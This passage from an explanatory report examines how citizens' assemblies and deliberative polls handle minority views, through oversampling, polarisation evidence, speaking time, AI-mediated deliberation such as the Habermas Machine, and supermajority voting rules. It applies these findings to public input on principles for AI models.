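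British respondents cared more about shared views than shared backgrounds. Kalayci and colleagues showed them pairs of fictional assembly members and asked which would represent them better. Party affiliation, when shown, influenced their choices most, followed by climate concern if the assembly was about the climate. Traits such as age, region and gender generally mattered less. One respondent wrote, "I couldn't care less about my representative's background". Another thought demographic traits were irrelevant to who represented them personally, but still wanted disabled people and ethnic minorities to be included. Because respondents judged individual members, the survey does not show what mix of people they would want on a whole panel. The Loop's *How minipublics can help democracy* describes other survey research in which people valued the presence of their own group but also wanted a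 wide mix. Unionist respondents, for example, thought it important to include Irish nationalists.

### Extra seats for small groups

The obvious remedy for a group's small numbers is to oversample it, which means giving it more seats than its share of the population. For example, British Columbia reserved seats for Indigenous people on its 2004 assembly. Oversampling is most needed when a panel discusses a small group that few of the panel's members belong to, as in the deliberative polls on Indigenous Australians and on the Roma in Bulgaria.

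*Local Evidence and Diversity in Minipublics* (Bardhi and Bobkova, 2022) models a policymaker who consults a panel of citizens, each of whom can find out how a policy would affect people like them. In this model, the best panel has more people from the margins of society and fewer from near the middle than a representative panel would. Because the policymaker makes the decision, the result supports having more people from a small group give evidence, but it doesn't support giving the group more votes.

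The main objection to oversampling is that it gives people unequal chances of a seat. If a group that makes up 5% of the public receives 20 of 100 seats, each of its members has 4.75 times the chance of a seat that anyone else has. Flanigan and colleagues quote the sociologist Fredrik Engelstad, who called equality the "strongest normative argument in favour of sortition". Stone holds that an equal lottery is the only just way to distribute a public office to which everyone has an equal claim.

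Ordinary quotas also give volunteers unequal chances of selection, but only to bring a group back to its share of the public, whereas oversampling takes a group above its share. *Rethinking Representation and Diversity in Deliberative Minipublics* (Steel, Bolduc and colleagues, 2020) points out that representativeness and diversity can conflict, and recommends choosing between recruitment methods according to the panel's purpose. A panel meant to find problems with a draft constitution has good reason to oversample, while a panel whose votes will decide the contents has more reason to keep chances equal.

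Somebody must also decide which groups receive extra seats. Mansbridge discusses a well-known complaint that no principle could justify including some groups and excluding others, such as left-handers or redheads. She answers that a group's perspective belongs in a discussion when it is relevant to the decision, so left-handers should help choose surgical instruments but need no seats on most other panels. For lasting arrangements, she would also ask whether the group is under-represented, whether its members think they can represent themselves, and whether more powerful groups once kept them out. These tests favour groups with a recognised history of exclusion and would do little for people whose only common trait is an unpopular opinion about AI.

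A compromise is to oversample for the discussion and then reweight the votes. Suppose again that a group making up 5% of the public has 20 of 100 seats, which is enough for two members at each of ten tables. When the panel votes, each group member's vote counts as 0.25 and each of the other 80 votes as about 1.19, so the group has 5% of the total vote. The organisers also get a better measure of the group's opinion, because it rests on 20 people instead of five.

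Reweighting conflicts with Christiano's standard of visibly equal treatment, because counting someone's vote as a quarter of a vote looks insulting even when the arithmetic is fair. Organisers could avoid this by letting the extra participants speak but not vote, although that might seem no more respectful.

The weights can also reverse a result. Suppose all 20 members of the group oppose a principle, while the other 80 people support it by 48 to 32. If every vote counts equally, the principle fails by 52 to 48. After reweighting, it passes by 57 to 43, the same result as on a 100-person panel with only five members of the group, if the other 95 people split in the same proportions as the 80. The 15 extra members of the group can change that result only if they persuade some of the other 80 before the vote.

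## Does deliberation before the vote change the result for minorities?

Discussion can change a vote in three ways. People in the majority may change their minds, people in the minority may give way, or both sides may find a proposal that neither had considered. Organisers usually report the average opinion before and after the discussion, but those averages can't show which of the three happened.

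Suppose 100 people rate a principle from 0 to 10, and everyone who rates it above 5 will vote for it. At the start, 60 people rate it 8 and 40 rate it 3.

| | Ratings | Average | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discussion | 60 people at 8, 40 at 3 | 6 | 60 |
| The minority gives way | 100 people at 6 | 6 | 100 |
| Part of the majority changes its mind | 40 people at 10, 20 at 4, 40 at 3 | 6 | 40 |
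| Twelve people on each side switch | 60 people at 8, 40 at 3 | 6 | 60 |

The average is 6 in every case, although the principle passes unanimously in one and fails in another. A new proposal would not appear in the table, because the survey questions are the same before and after deliberation.

Even full ratings do not show why a minority gave way. The 40 opponents no longer have a complaint if a good argument persuaded them. But if they went along with the others to avoid conflict, deliberation left them worse off, because they still lose and the vote no longer records their objection.

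### Group polarisation

Discussion can also strengthen the majority's existing views. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2009) describes an experiment with small groups of French citizens who liked their president and mildly distrusted American intentions over foreign aid. After talking to each other, they liked the president more and distrusted the United States much more. This effect, in which discussion moves a group's members further in the direction they already leaned, is called group polarisation.

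One common explanation is that in a group that leans one way, most of the arguments people hear support that side. Another is that people want the others to think well of them, so they adjust their position once they see where the group is heading. Both effects work against someone who disagrees with the rest.

In 2005 Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie tested the effect on about 60 people from two cities in Colorado, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Each group had about six people, all from the same city. The groups discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, and tried to agree on an answer. In their private answers afterwards, the Boulder residents were more liberal than before and the Colorado Springs residents were more conservative. Disagreement within the groups also shrank, which could mean that the few dissenters had given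 way.

### The evidence from 21 deliberative polls

Supporters of deliberative polling reply that these groups were one-sided and had no moderator or balanced briefing. A team that included the format's inventor pooled 21 deliberative polls to test whether the same thing happens when organisers fix these problems. Eleven of the polls were in the United States, five in Britain and the rest in Australia, Bulgaria, China and the European Union. They involved 5,736 people in 372 small groups. Each group discussed several issues, which gave the researchers 2,601 group-issue pairs to analyse.

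They looked for three changes that critics fear, on a scale where 0 is complete opposition to a policy and 1 is complete support.

| Change within a group | Share of cases | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation: members' opinions move closer together | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Polarisation: the average moves towards the nearer extreme | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination: the average moves towards the initial view of the more advantaged members | 44.7% to 48.5% | −0.015 to 0.008 |

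A negative size means the opposite change was larger on average. The "advantaged" members were men, people with above-average education or income for that poll, or people with all three advantages. All three changes were tiny, and polarisation and domination happened slightly less than half the time. The changes were tiny even though the typical participant moved by about a fifth of the scale, because people moved in different directions. Advantaged and disadvantaged members also moved towards each other, and the advantaged usually moved slightly further.

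This is good evidence against the claim that discussion always polarises people or lets the privileged win. It is less informative about people with unpopular opinions, who may themselves be privileged. Slight moderation may also leave the vote unchanged. If a group's average support falls from 0.70 to 0.68, its majority is a little less enthusiastic but probably still wins.

The results also come from a format that requires no joint decision. Organisers discourage shows of hands, and everyone answers the final questionnaire in private. The researchers thought these features, along with random assignment to groups, helped explain why they found so little conformity. A panel that chooses a list of AI principles must reach a joint decision, but it can discuss them without interim votes and then hold a secret ballot.

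An experiment in Finland supports the reply about moderation more directly. Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund (2019) gathered like-minded people to discuss the position of Swedish, the country's minority language. Groups that talked freely became more extreme, while a facilitator and discussion rules reduced this effect. Other evidence is more mixed. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 80 papers, by Caluwaerts and colleagues, in which about as many papers reported that deliberation increased polarisation as reported that it reduced it. The papers defined polarisation differently, which may explain some of the disagreement.

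### When the majority discusses a minority

Two deliberative polls dealt with policies towards a small ethnic group. One of them brought about 340 Australians to Canberra in February 2001 to discuss reconciliation with the country's Indigenous peoples. Indigenous people were then a little over 2% of the population, so a random sample would have left most discussion groups without any. The organisers recruited additional Indigenous participants and placed them in some of the groups. Over the weekend, support for an apology to the "stolen generations", Indigenous children whom the authorities had removed from their families, rose from under half of participants to about two thirds.

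In the 2007 poll in Sofia, support for separate Roma neighbourhoods fell by about half. Support for closing the separate Roma schools and taking the children to mixed ones rose from 42% to 66%.

Most of the people who changed their minds must have belonged to the ethnic majority, because Indigenous Australians and Roma were too small a share of their samples to produce shifts of 20 points or more, even if every one of them had changed sides.

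They may have done so because they read briefing materials, questioned experts, or, in some cases, met people from the group whose future they were discussing. Everyone received the same briefing, but only some groups included Indigenous participants, so comparing the groups offers a way to separate these influences. If participants were assigned at random and the groups with Indigenous members changed more than the others, personal contact would be a likely cause.

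Both topics also made it easier for people to change their minds, because many Australians and Bulgarians knew little about how the smaller group lived. The same could be true of a principle about disabled users or people on parole. A dispute over whether a chatbot should put free speech before protection from insult is different, because both sides may know all the relevant facts and still rank the values differently.

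### Who speaks and how the group decides

A minority can persuade the majority only if its members speak and the others listen. Siu, who helps run the Stanford laboratory behind many deliberative polls, argues that a well-structured discussion keeps differences in skill and status from becoming differences in influence. In an earlier analysis of such polls, Siu found that advantaged and disadvantaged participants spoke for about the same length of time. Myers and Mendelberg (2013), in *Political Deliberation*, review research on small groups and distinguish the context of a discussion, including who takes part and what rule the group will use to decide, from how the discussion proceeds.

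For *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012), Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker formed 94 groups of five people, with zero to five women in each. Each group had to choose a principle for sharing out income, such as guaranteeing everyone a minimum, and knew the principle would apply to money its members were about to earn. The researchers told some groups to decide by majority rule and others to decide unanimously, then recorded how long each person spoke.

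Across the mixed groups, women spoke for less than three quarters as long as men. The gap was large when women were outnumbered and the group used majority rule. It disappeared when a group with few women had to decide unanimously, presumably because the others could not reach a decision without the women's agreement. Under majority rule, women spoke as much as men only when women were a large majority of the group.

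Requiring unanimity helped whichever sex was outnumbered, so in groups with mostly women it gave the men a larger share of the conversation. Organisers can therefore protect women by requiring unanimity when they expect them to be in the minority, but majority rule serves women better when they are in the majority.

The groups' decisions changed along with the speaking time. In later work on the same groups, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Goedert found that women who were in the majority or favored by the decision rule talked more about children, the poor and other people in need. Their groups also tended to set a more generous minimum income. A minority's silence can therefore affect the content of a principle, even when nobody votes against it.

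The experiment concerned gender, and an outnumbered woman may share the opinions of the men around her. There is still reason to expect a similar result for an opinion minority, because the incentive is the same. Under majority rule, three people who agree in a group of five can ignore the other two. Requiring unanimity makes them bargain, but it also lets one stubborn person block a decision. Citizens' assemblies usually set a threshold between the two.

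How much people say may matter almost as much as how they vote. Goyal and colleagues examined a 2021 deliberative poll, run with 38 American colleges and universities, in which 617 people discussed political, climate and economic reform in 116 groups. They had a language model classify 6,232 remarks as opposing a proposal (0), neutral (1) or supporting it (2). When the average remark in a group was one point more favourable, the group's opinion rose by an extra 1.6 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Even people who said nothing about the proposal shifted by 1.2 points.

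When everyone has equal speaking time, the larger side does most of the talking. In a group of eight supporters and two opponents who each speak once, the average remark scores 1.6. By this estimate, the group's opinion would end up about one point more favourable than if the remarks were balanced. To balance them, each opponent would have to speak four times as often as each supporter.

Remarks backed up with examples or personal stories were associated with larger shifts in opinion, while new information made no detectable difference. Describing a telling experience may therefore partly make up for being outnumbered. These are only correlations, and people who had already changed their minds after reading the briefing would also have spoken differently.

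### Letting a minority meet first

Members of a small group may speak more confidently if they have already talked among themselves. Political theorists call this enclave deliberation. A disadvantaged group first meets alone to compare experiences and work out what it wants, then takes its proposals to a mixed meeting.

An enclave is a like-minded group almost by definition, so discussion within it risks pushing members toward more extreme versions of the views they already hold. Sunstein described this danger in *The Law of Group Polarization* (2002), but he also wrote that enclaves may be the only places where some views get a proper hearing. Whether the danger outweighs the benefit seems to depend on how people run the meeting.

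Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond (2009) gave qualified support to deliberation in enclaves of people with little power. They studied a civic forum on public broadband in California's Silicon Valley that recruited mainly from groups with less access to the technology. The participants learned about the issue and gained confidence, much as people do in mixed forums. They also considered opposing views, avoided groupthink, and persuaded outsiders to take their conclusions seriously. The study covered a single case with no control group, so it shows only that an enclave can work well.

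Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2015) ran an experiment with 207 people in Finland. They sorted participants by their attitude to immigration, then randomly assigned them to like-minded or mixed groups, all with moderators and rules. Opponents of immigration who talked only to each other became somewhat more tolerant. This is reassuring about polarisation, but the participants were not a disadvantaged group preparing to face a majority.

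For AI principles, the main benefit of an enclave may be a better proposal, such as the former prisoners' rule about consulting a lawyer before a parole officer. In the example of the country with one official language, speakers of the regional language might propose that the chatbot answer in whatever language the user writes. Many people in the majority could accept that more easily than an attack on the national language. The enclave doesn't give the speakers any more votes, though, so the majority can still reject their proposal.

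### Deliberative polls on AI

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run several deliberative polls on AI and related technology, most of them with Meta, the owner of Facebook.

| Date | Subject | Participants | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Safety and governance in virtual worlds | 6,342 | 32 countries |
| October 2023 | How chatbots should treat users | 1,545 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States |
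| October 2024 | How AI agents should interact with users | Nearly 900 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey |
| October 2025 | Rules for algorithms that make decisions about people | 254 | United States |
| November 2025 | When and how people should use AI agents | 503 | India, United States |

Participants met by video in small groups. An automated moderator managed a queue, limited each turn to 45 seconds and encouraged quiet members to speak.

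*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 2023 poll, which also surveyed 1,108 people who did not take part in the discussions. The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose in every country, most in Spain, from 65.8% to 74.6%. In Spain and the United States, agreement that chatbots reproduce the biases in their training data also rose, by more than 11 points.

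The report comes closest to following an outnumbered group when it compares participants who had used a chatbot, about 60% of the total, with those who had not. Non-users were generally more cautious, and were much less willing to let chatbots say offensive things. After the discussions, the gap generally narrowed because each side moved towards the other, but that doesn't show who would have won a vote. If the users' average support for a proposal fell from 7 to 6.5 and the non-users' rose from 3 to 3.5, most users would probably still be in favour and most non-users against.

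The people who completed the study may also differ from those who did not. YouGov, the polling company, interviewed 16,344 people, and 9.4% of them became participants. Of those selected for the discussions, 39% took part, while 74% of those selected for the comparison group completed its surveys. Weighting by age, gender and education corrects for some of the differences, but not for a greater willingness to spend a weekend discussing chatbots.

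Goyal and colleagues reanalysed the 2022 and 2023 polls to find shifts in opinion that averages hide. For every pair of participants, they checked whether the one who favoured a proposal more before the discussion still favoured it more afterwards. Many pairs change order if sceptics and supporters switch sides, but none do if everyone's opinion moves the same distance in the same direction.

Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that kept their order minus the share that reversed it. In 2022 the median τ across 71 questions was 0.248 for people who deliberated and 0.296 for people who only answered the surveys. In 2023 the medians across 44 questions were 0.327 and 0.385. Deliberation reshuffled opinions more than answering surveys alone did on 97% of the questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023.

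The effect is consistent but small. A τ of 0.248 means that about 38% of pairs changed order, compared with 35% among people who did not deliberate. Most of the changes come from people answering the same question differently on another day, and deliberation added only 2 or 3 percentage points.

Deliberation also made people more divided on some questions. In 2022 disagreement increased on 28 of the 71 questions among people who deliberated, but on only two among those who didn't. In 2023 deliberation mostly brought people together, and disagreement increased on only four of 44 questions. Organisers therefore can't be sure whether discussion will lead to consensus.

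Reshuffling is mildly good news for a persistent minority, because it suggests that some people leave their original side. But Goyal and colleagues measured it one question at a time, so we can't tell whether the same people would still lose most of the votes. To find out, they would have to check whether a person's answer to one question predicted their other answers less well after the discussion.

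The 2024 poll covered 19 proposals in five countries, and Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) treats it as five separate deliberations, with 1,033 people in the control group. Participants wanted to be told what an agent was doing and to choose what it remembered about them. According to *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from the Stanford centre that houses the lab, gender had no significant or consistent influence on how people rated the proposals, so women were not a persistent minority on these questions. The summary also reports that the claim that people will feel less lonely with AI lost support, although it had gained support in all four countries a year earlier. The countries and the technology were different, but discussion evidently does not always move opinion in the same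 direction, even on the same question.

The two polls in late 2025 had a wider range of sponsors and subjects. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* covered proposals from a Colorado law on algorithms used in areas such as work, housing and health care. It involved 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with separate control groups of 273 and 67. In November, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for a poll on AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user.

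In the November poll, participants found a proposal that both sides might accept. *People Shaping AI*, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that they were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but wary of using them for medical or financial ones. During the discussions, they became open to riskier uses if the user had to approve an action before the agent completed it. A yes-or-no vote on whether agents may handle money would have produced winners and losers, whereas requiring approval gives cautious people some control without denying the service to everyone else. The published findings don't give the number of sceptics who accepted this condition.

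Participants in both countries also preferred agents that adapt to a user's culture. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that they wanted agents to ask users about their preferences instead of guessing them from language or location. A principle like this could have majority support and still protect people who differ from the majority around them.

### The Habermas Machine

In all of these polls, people had to find common ground themselves. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI system designed to find it for them. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who proposed that people deliberating under ideal conditions will agree. More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part, usually in groups of five, and discussed questions such as whether to lower the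 voting age to 16.

Group members never talk to each other. Each person privately writes a short opinion. One language model turns the opinions into many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system then holds a simulated election in which every member's predicted ranking counts equally and similar statements cannot split the vote. The members rank the leading statements and write private criticisms of the winner. The system drafts new statements based on the criticisms, the members rank those too, and finally they choose between the first winner and the revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes for each question.

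People preferred the system's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were randomly chosen participants, not professionals, though the researchers had trained them and promised them a bonus for each winning statement. People preferred the revised statement to the first one in about two thirds of cases. In one set of groups, the share whose members were all on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not increase when people only read and rated one another's opinions.

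To measure dissenters' influence, the researchers used software to place each opinion and each group statement on a line from disagreement to agreement. They calculated what mixture of majority and minority opinions would put the statement where it was. On average, the minority made up 29% of a group, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the mixture for the first statement. This weight rose to 0.36 in the statement revised after the criticisms. If the majority's opinions were at 100 on the line and the minority's at 0, the first statement would be at 71 and the revised one at 64.

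Participants' own opinions more often moved towards the majority, even though the wording of the statement moved towards the dissenters. The initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of the discussions that began with a disagreement, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Dissenters therefore gain from the process if the group adopts the statement, but if the group returns to the original question and votes, they are more likely to have lost support than gained it.

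Minority views sometimes won majority support after discussion. The researchers also ran an online assembly of 200 people, chosen to resemble the UK population, who discussed nine questions over three weeks. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, usually a left-wing cause, rose from 39% to 51%. Support for encouraging national pride, usually a right-wing cause, rose from 42% to 57%. Opinions on Brexit did not change.

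Tessler and colleagues say their system avoids tyranny of the majority. Their evidence is an average, and *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) objects that an average guarantees nothing in a particular case. An average weight of 0.36 could mean 0.60 in half of the groups and 0.12 in the other half. The method also sorts people by whether they agreed or disagreed with a single statement. Someone who supports a lower voting age for an unusual reason counts as part of the majority, and the figure would not show whether the final text ignored that reason.

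Independent raters judged that the system captured the majority's perspective better than the human mediators did, but saw no difference in whether the statements included the minority's view. The majority could also object to the extra weight that the revised statements give dissenters. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) uses a minority's share of the group as the standard of fairness, and by that standard dissenters get too much weight.

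Other critics object to the goal of maximising agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that a system built for this goal may conflict with people's freedom to work out their views together. On Volpe's reading, Habermas did not think deliberation should be steered towards consensus. Palomo Hernández adds that choosing what to maximise, what to train on and how to combine rankings already involves a view of what deliberation is for. In *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) raise a similar concern that software that picks out the most widely accepted opinions can obscure real conflicts and erase minority voices.

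Tessler and colleagues answer that a group statement can describe a disagreement instead of expressing a single view, and that people may endorse it because they think the description is fair. That works for a report on public opinion, but a principle used to train a model has to specify what the model should do. If the statement says that half the group wants one thing and half wants another, someone else has to make the decision.

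### Agents that deliberate for people

A more recent proposal replaces the people in the discussion with AI agents. Prabhu (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested agents that each represent one person and negotiate over AI policy with other people's agents. This would let people be represented in far more discussions than they have time to join, including ones that depend on a company's confidential information. In a study with 746 people, most preferred to take part themselves, but they preferred the agents to giving their opinions to a single AI model, and rated the agent process almost as fair as taking part directly.

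The agents reliably moved policies towards what their principals wanted, and those instructed to be wordier or less cooperative moved them further. A small group that knew this could gain influence out of proportion to its size, while one that told its agents to be brief and polite could lose influence. Organisers could remove part of the advantage by giving every agent the same length limit, as the Stanford platform does by limiting each person's turn to 45 seconds.

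## How do citizens' assemblies take decisions and record dissent?

After discussion, most assemblies vote by secret ballot. Some adopt proposals supported by more than half of the members, while others require a larger share, often 80%. A higher threshold lets a smaller minority block a proposal but doesn't help it pass its own. Vote counts and minority reports record the disagreement and the reasons for it, but don't change the decision.

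### Simple majorities in British Columbia

In 2004 an assembly of citizens in British Columbia considered whether the Canadian province should change its electoral system. Staff drew one man and one woman from each of 79 districts. The technical volume of *Making Every Vote Count* (2004), the assembly's report, reports that staff then found the draw had missed the province's Indigenous communities almost entirely. The chair got permission to add two members. Staff wrote to everyone who had attended a selection meeting without winning a seat, and chose an Indigenous man and an Indigenous woman from those who replied. Indigenous people were then about 4% of the population, so a proportional panel of 160 would have had six or seven Indigenous members. The two new members could speak from experience, but their votes could not have changed any of the main results.

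The members also changed how their small discussion groups reported to the full assembly. At first each group reported its common view, but many members felt this under-represented minority positions. If every group had split six to four the same way, the assembly would have heard only one side. From September, individual members presented their own views instead.

The assembly took its main decisions by secret ballot in October. It compared two voting systems that give parties seats roughly in proportion to their votes. Under the single transferable vote, voters rank candidates in districts that elect several representatives. A mixed-member system combines local representatives with seats filled from party lists.

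| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Which alternative would serve the province best? | Single transferable vote 123, mixed-member system 31 |
| Should the province keep its current system? | Yes 11, no 142 |
| Should the assembly recommend the single transferable vote? | Yes 146, no 7 |

Most of the 31 members who lost the first vote supported the winning system the next day. Only seven members voted against it, and at most seven of the 160 did not vote, so at least 17 of the 31 must have voted for it. Because the assembly chose between the alternatives before comparing the winner with the current system, these members could show that they preferred their second choice to no change.

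The 123 votes were 79.9% of those cast, so an 80% threshold would have blocked the choice by one vote. The members wrote the main volume of *Making Every Vote Count* (2004) as "we", but they also set out the case for the existing system and its tendency to produce majority governments, and acknowledged that some people would regret losing those governments.

The province then held a referendum with a higher threshold. The new system needed 60% of the vote overall and a majority in at least 60% of the districts. In May 2005 it won a majority in 77 of the 79 districts but only 57.7% of the vote, so it failed. The existing system was the default, so the 42.3% who voted No kept the system they preferred.

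### Ballots in sequence in Ireland

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 had 99 members and a chair, the judge Mary Laffoy. Its first subject was Article 40.3.3 of the constitution, which gave the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's and prevented parliament from legalising most abortions. The Citizens' Assembly (2017) published the results of the secret ballots its members cast in April 2017. Each ballot depended on the result of the one before.

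| Decision | Votes | Winning share |
|---|---|---|
| Do not keep the article in full | 79 to 12 | 87% |
| Replace or amend it instead of deleting it | 50 to 39 | 56% |
| Let parliament decide the law on abortion | 51 to 38 | 57% |
| Make abortion lawful without restriction as to reasons | Percentage only | 64% |

An 80% threshold would have allowed only the first of these decisions. The assembly would have told parliament to change the constitution, but not how. The threshold would also have blocked a recommendation similar to the change that 66.4% of voters approved in the 2018 referendum.

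The members also voted on 12 specific reasons for allowing abortion. Support ranged from 72% for socio-economic reasons to 99% for a serious physical risk to the woman's life. These votes showed agreement that a single yes-or-no question would have missed. For example, 89% supported allowing abortion after rape, which must have included at least two thirds of the members who did not support unrestricted abortion.

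The result of a later ballot can depend on whether the people who lost an earlier one still take part. In Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, 64% of members supported abortion without restriction as to reasons. Of these, 48% wanted a limit of 12 weeks, 44% wanted 22 weeks and 8% wanted no limit. If these members alone had voted between 12 and 22 weeks, 22 would probably have won by 52% to 48%, because those who wanted no limit would presumably prefer the later one. If the other 36% had voted too and preferred the stricter limit, 12 weeks would have won by about 67% to 33%. Similarly, if a panel on AI decides that a model may give political opinions, it should let the members who opposed this help decide when the model may do so.

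Members suggested issues to include on the ballots and revised the wording of the third and fourth before voting. I-CONnect's *Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly* reports that the second result still confused people who had expected a vote to delete the article, partly because of the order of the ballots. Amnesty International (2017) complained that doubts about the legal effects of deletion had come up too late for proper debate. A minority can therefore have a fair complaint about how organisers prepared a question, even if they counted every vote correctly.

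Members who lost a vote could put their views on record in two ways. In Laffoy (2017), *Closing Speech by Chairperson, Ms. Justice Mary Laffoy*, the chair promised that the report would include dissenting "votes and voices". Members also wrote down concerns that the ballots had not covered. The Journal's *Citizens' Assembly* reports that these comments influenced five further recommendations, on subjects such as sex education and care during pregnancy. But Laffoy said the exercise would identify "consensus issues", so a comment was more likely to become a recommendation if many other members agreed with it.

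Vote counts also don't show whether the same people lost repeatedly. The 12 people who wanted to keep the article and the 39 who wanted to delete it probably held opposite views, but a reader who saw only the totals could not tell whether they were two groups or one that kept losing. At Ireland's earlier Constitutional Convention, organisers announced results as percentages and later destroyed the ballot papers, according to a background note from the Citizens' Assembly (2017). This protected members' privacy but made it impossible to learn from the papers how the losing votes were distributed.

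### Ballots that record strength of feeling

Climate Assembly UK let its members express degrees of support. Six parliamentary committees commissioned the assembly, and in 2020 its 108 members considered how the country should reach net zero emissions. On many questions they voted in secret on a scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement, with a middle option for people who did not mind or were unsure. On other questions they ranked whole scenarios.

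The assembly's report, *The Path to Net Zero* (2020), gave the results along with members' reasons for and against each option. For electricity, 95% agreed or strongly agreed that offshore wind should be part of the plan, compared with 81% for solar power and 78% for onshore wind. Support was lower for bioenergy (40%), nuclear power (34%) and fossil fuels with carbon capture (22%). If the assembly had required 80% support, onshore wind and fossil fuels with carbon capture could both have been listed simply as rejected. Because the report published the full results, the committees could see that onshore wind had far more support, and why some members objected.

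Reporting is less informative when members vote on packages. The French Citizens' Convention for the Climate took most of its final votes in 2020 on groups of related proposals. A member who disliked only one measure in a group could oppose it only by voting against the whole group.

Some Australian facilitators, including the firm MosaicLab, ask members whether they love a proposal, like it, can live with it, lament it or loathe it. The proposal passes if at least 80% can live with it or better. Suppose 26 members of a 50-person panel love or like a principle, 15 can live with it and nine lament or loathe it. If only those who love or like it vote Yes on an ordinary ballot, it gets 52% and fails under an 80% rule. On the five-point scale, it gets 82% and passes. The scale makes it harder for people with mild reservations to block a principle by accident, while 11 people with serious objections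 can still block it. The organisers have to trust members to answer honestly, because anyone who wants to block a principle can claim to loathe it.

This kind of ballot could also help a panel draft AI principles. If 10 people loathe a principle and 40 merely like it, the panel has a good reason to try different wording before voting again.

### Snohomish County's 80% threshold

In 2026 Snohomish County, near Seattle, held an assembly on how its government should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports 40 participants. *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, sponsored by a company whose chief executive addressed the assembly, reports that organisers chose 40 people, but only 32 came on the first day and 29 voted at the end.

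*Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (KNKX, 2026) reports that each recommendation from the county's citizens' assembly needed at least 80% support. Of more than 50 proposals, 35 passed, according to Sanford's *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies* (2026). The approved proposals included telling residents when county staff use AI to answer their emails, leaving final decisions to humans and creating a board to oversee the county's AI systems.

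With 29 people voting, a proposal needed 24 votes to reach 80%. One proposal, that the county should use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace whole departments or types of job, got 79%. If everyone voted, 23 people supported it and it failed by one vote. The other six kept it off the main list, though they may have had different reasons for not supporting it.

KNKX reports that the assembly's final document also included several dozen proposals that missed the threshold but got between 50% and 80% support, under the label "broad support". Councillors could therefore see that most members opposed replacing whole departments. But the two lists are easy to confuse. Richmond (2026), in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*, used "broad support" for the 35 recommendations that had passed. The second list also leaves out proposals without majority support, such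 as one that 40% of members want.

The one unanimous proposal was that the county should use AI only if it was the best solution after weighing factors such as accuracy and accountability. Seven others got more than 95%, so at most one of the 29 members did not vote for each. One of these recommended considering the county's present and future budget. As in Anthropic's experiment, a high threshold favoured general principles that few people object to. Another of the seven was more specific, requiring the county to tell residents immediately when they are communicating with an AI system.

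Members voted anonymously on their phones while a screen showed the running total. Anonymity protects dissenters from pressure, but a live total may restore some of that pressure. Someone who sees a proposal at 79% knows that one more vote will probably pass it, and may vote differently from someone who voted earlier. Hiding the total until everyone has voted would avoid this.

### What an 80% rule does for a minority

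Suppose a 50-member panel votes on principles for an AI model, and each principle needs 80% of the members, or 40 votes, to pass. The table shows what a group of members who always vote together can do on its own.

| Size of the group | More than half needed (26 votes) | 80% needed (40 votes) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 11 to 24 | Nothing | Block |
| 25 | Block | Block |
| 26 to 39 | Adopt or block | Block |
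| 40 or more | Adopt or block | Adopt or block |

If a principle needs a share *t* of the votes, any group with a share larger than 1 − *t* can block it. Under an 80% rule, blocking a principle therefore takes at least 11 members of a 50-member panel. If the panel splits 39 to 11 on every principle, the 39 cannot impose anything on the 11, but the 11 also get none of the principles they want. If it splits 40 to 10, the 40 win every time, just as they would under majority rule.

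Chance can decide which of these happens. If organisers draw 50 people at random, a group that makes up 20% of the public has about a 42% chance of getting the 11 seats it needs to block a proposal. The chance is about 12% for a group that makes up 15% of the public and 74% for one that makes up 25%. Chance would matter less in a larger panel. In a panel of 1,000, a group with 15% of the public would almost never be able to block anything, while one with 25% almost always could.

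Organisers also need to say how they will count abstentions. If five of the 50 members abstain and the rule requires 80% of the votes cast, a principle passes with 36 votes, and ten opponents can block it. If the rule requires 80% of all members, the principle still needs 40 votes, so each abstention has the same effect as a No.

In *Counting the Many* (2014), the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg argued that supermajority rules favour the status quo and that the minorities they protect are not necessarily vulnerable. Such a rule helps an outvoted group that likes the current arrangements, but a group that suffers under them needs more allies to change them than it would under majority rule. Suppose an existing chatbot handles a regional language badly and 35 of the 50 panel members want a principle to correct this. The principle would pass under majority rule, but under an 80% rule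 the other 15 could block it.

### Who sets the default for an AI model?

If a panel advising a government fails to agree, the existing law usually stays in force. When the panel advises an AI developer instead, the developer's existing constitution and training determine what the model does, as they did on the questions that divided Anthropic's and OpenAI's participants. The developer therefore sets the default even if it has no vote on the panel.

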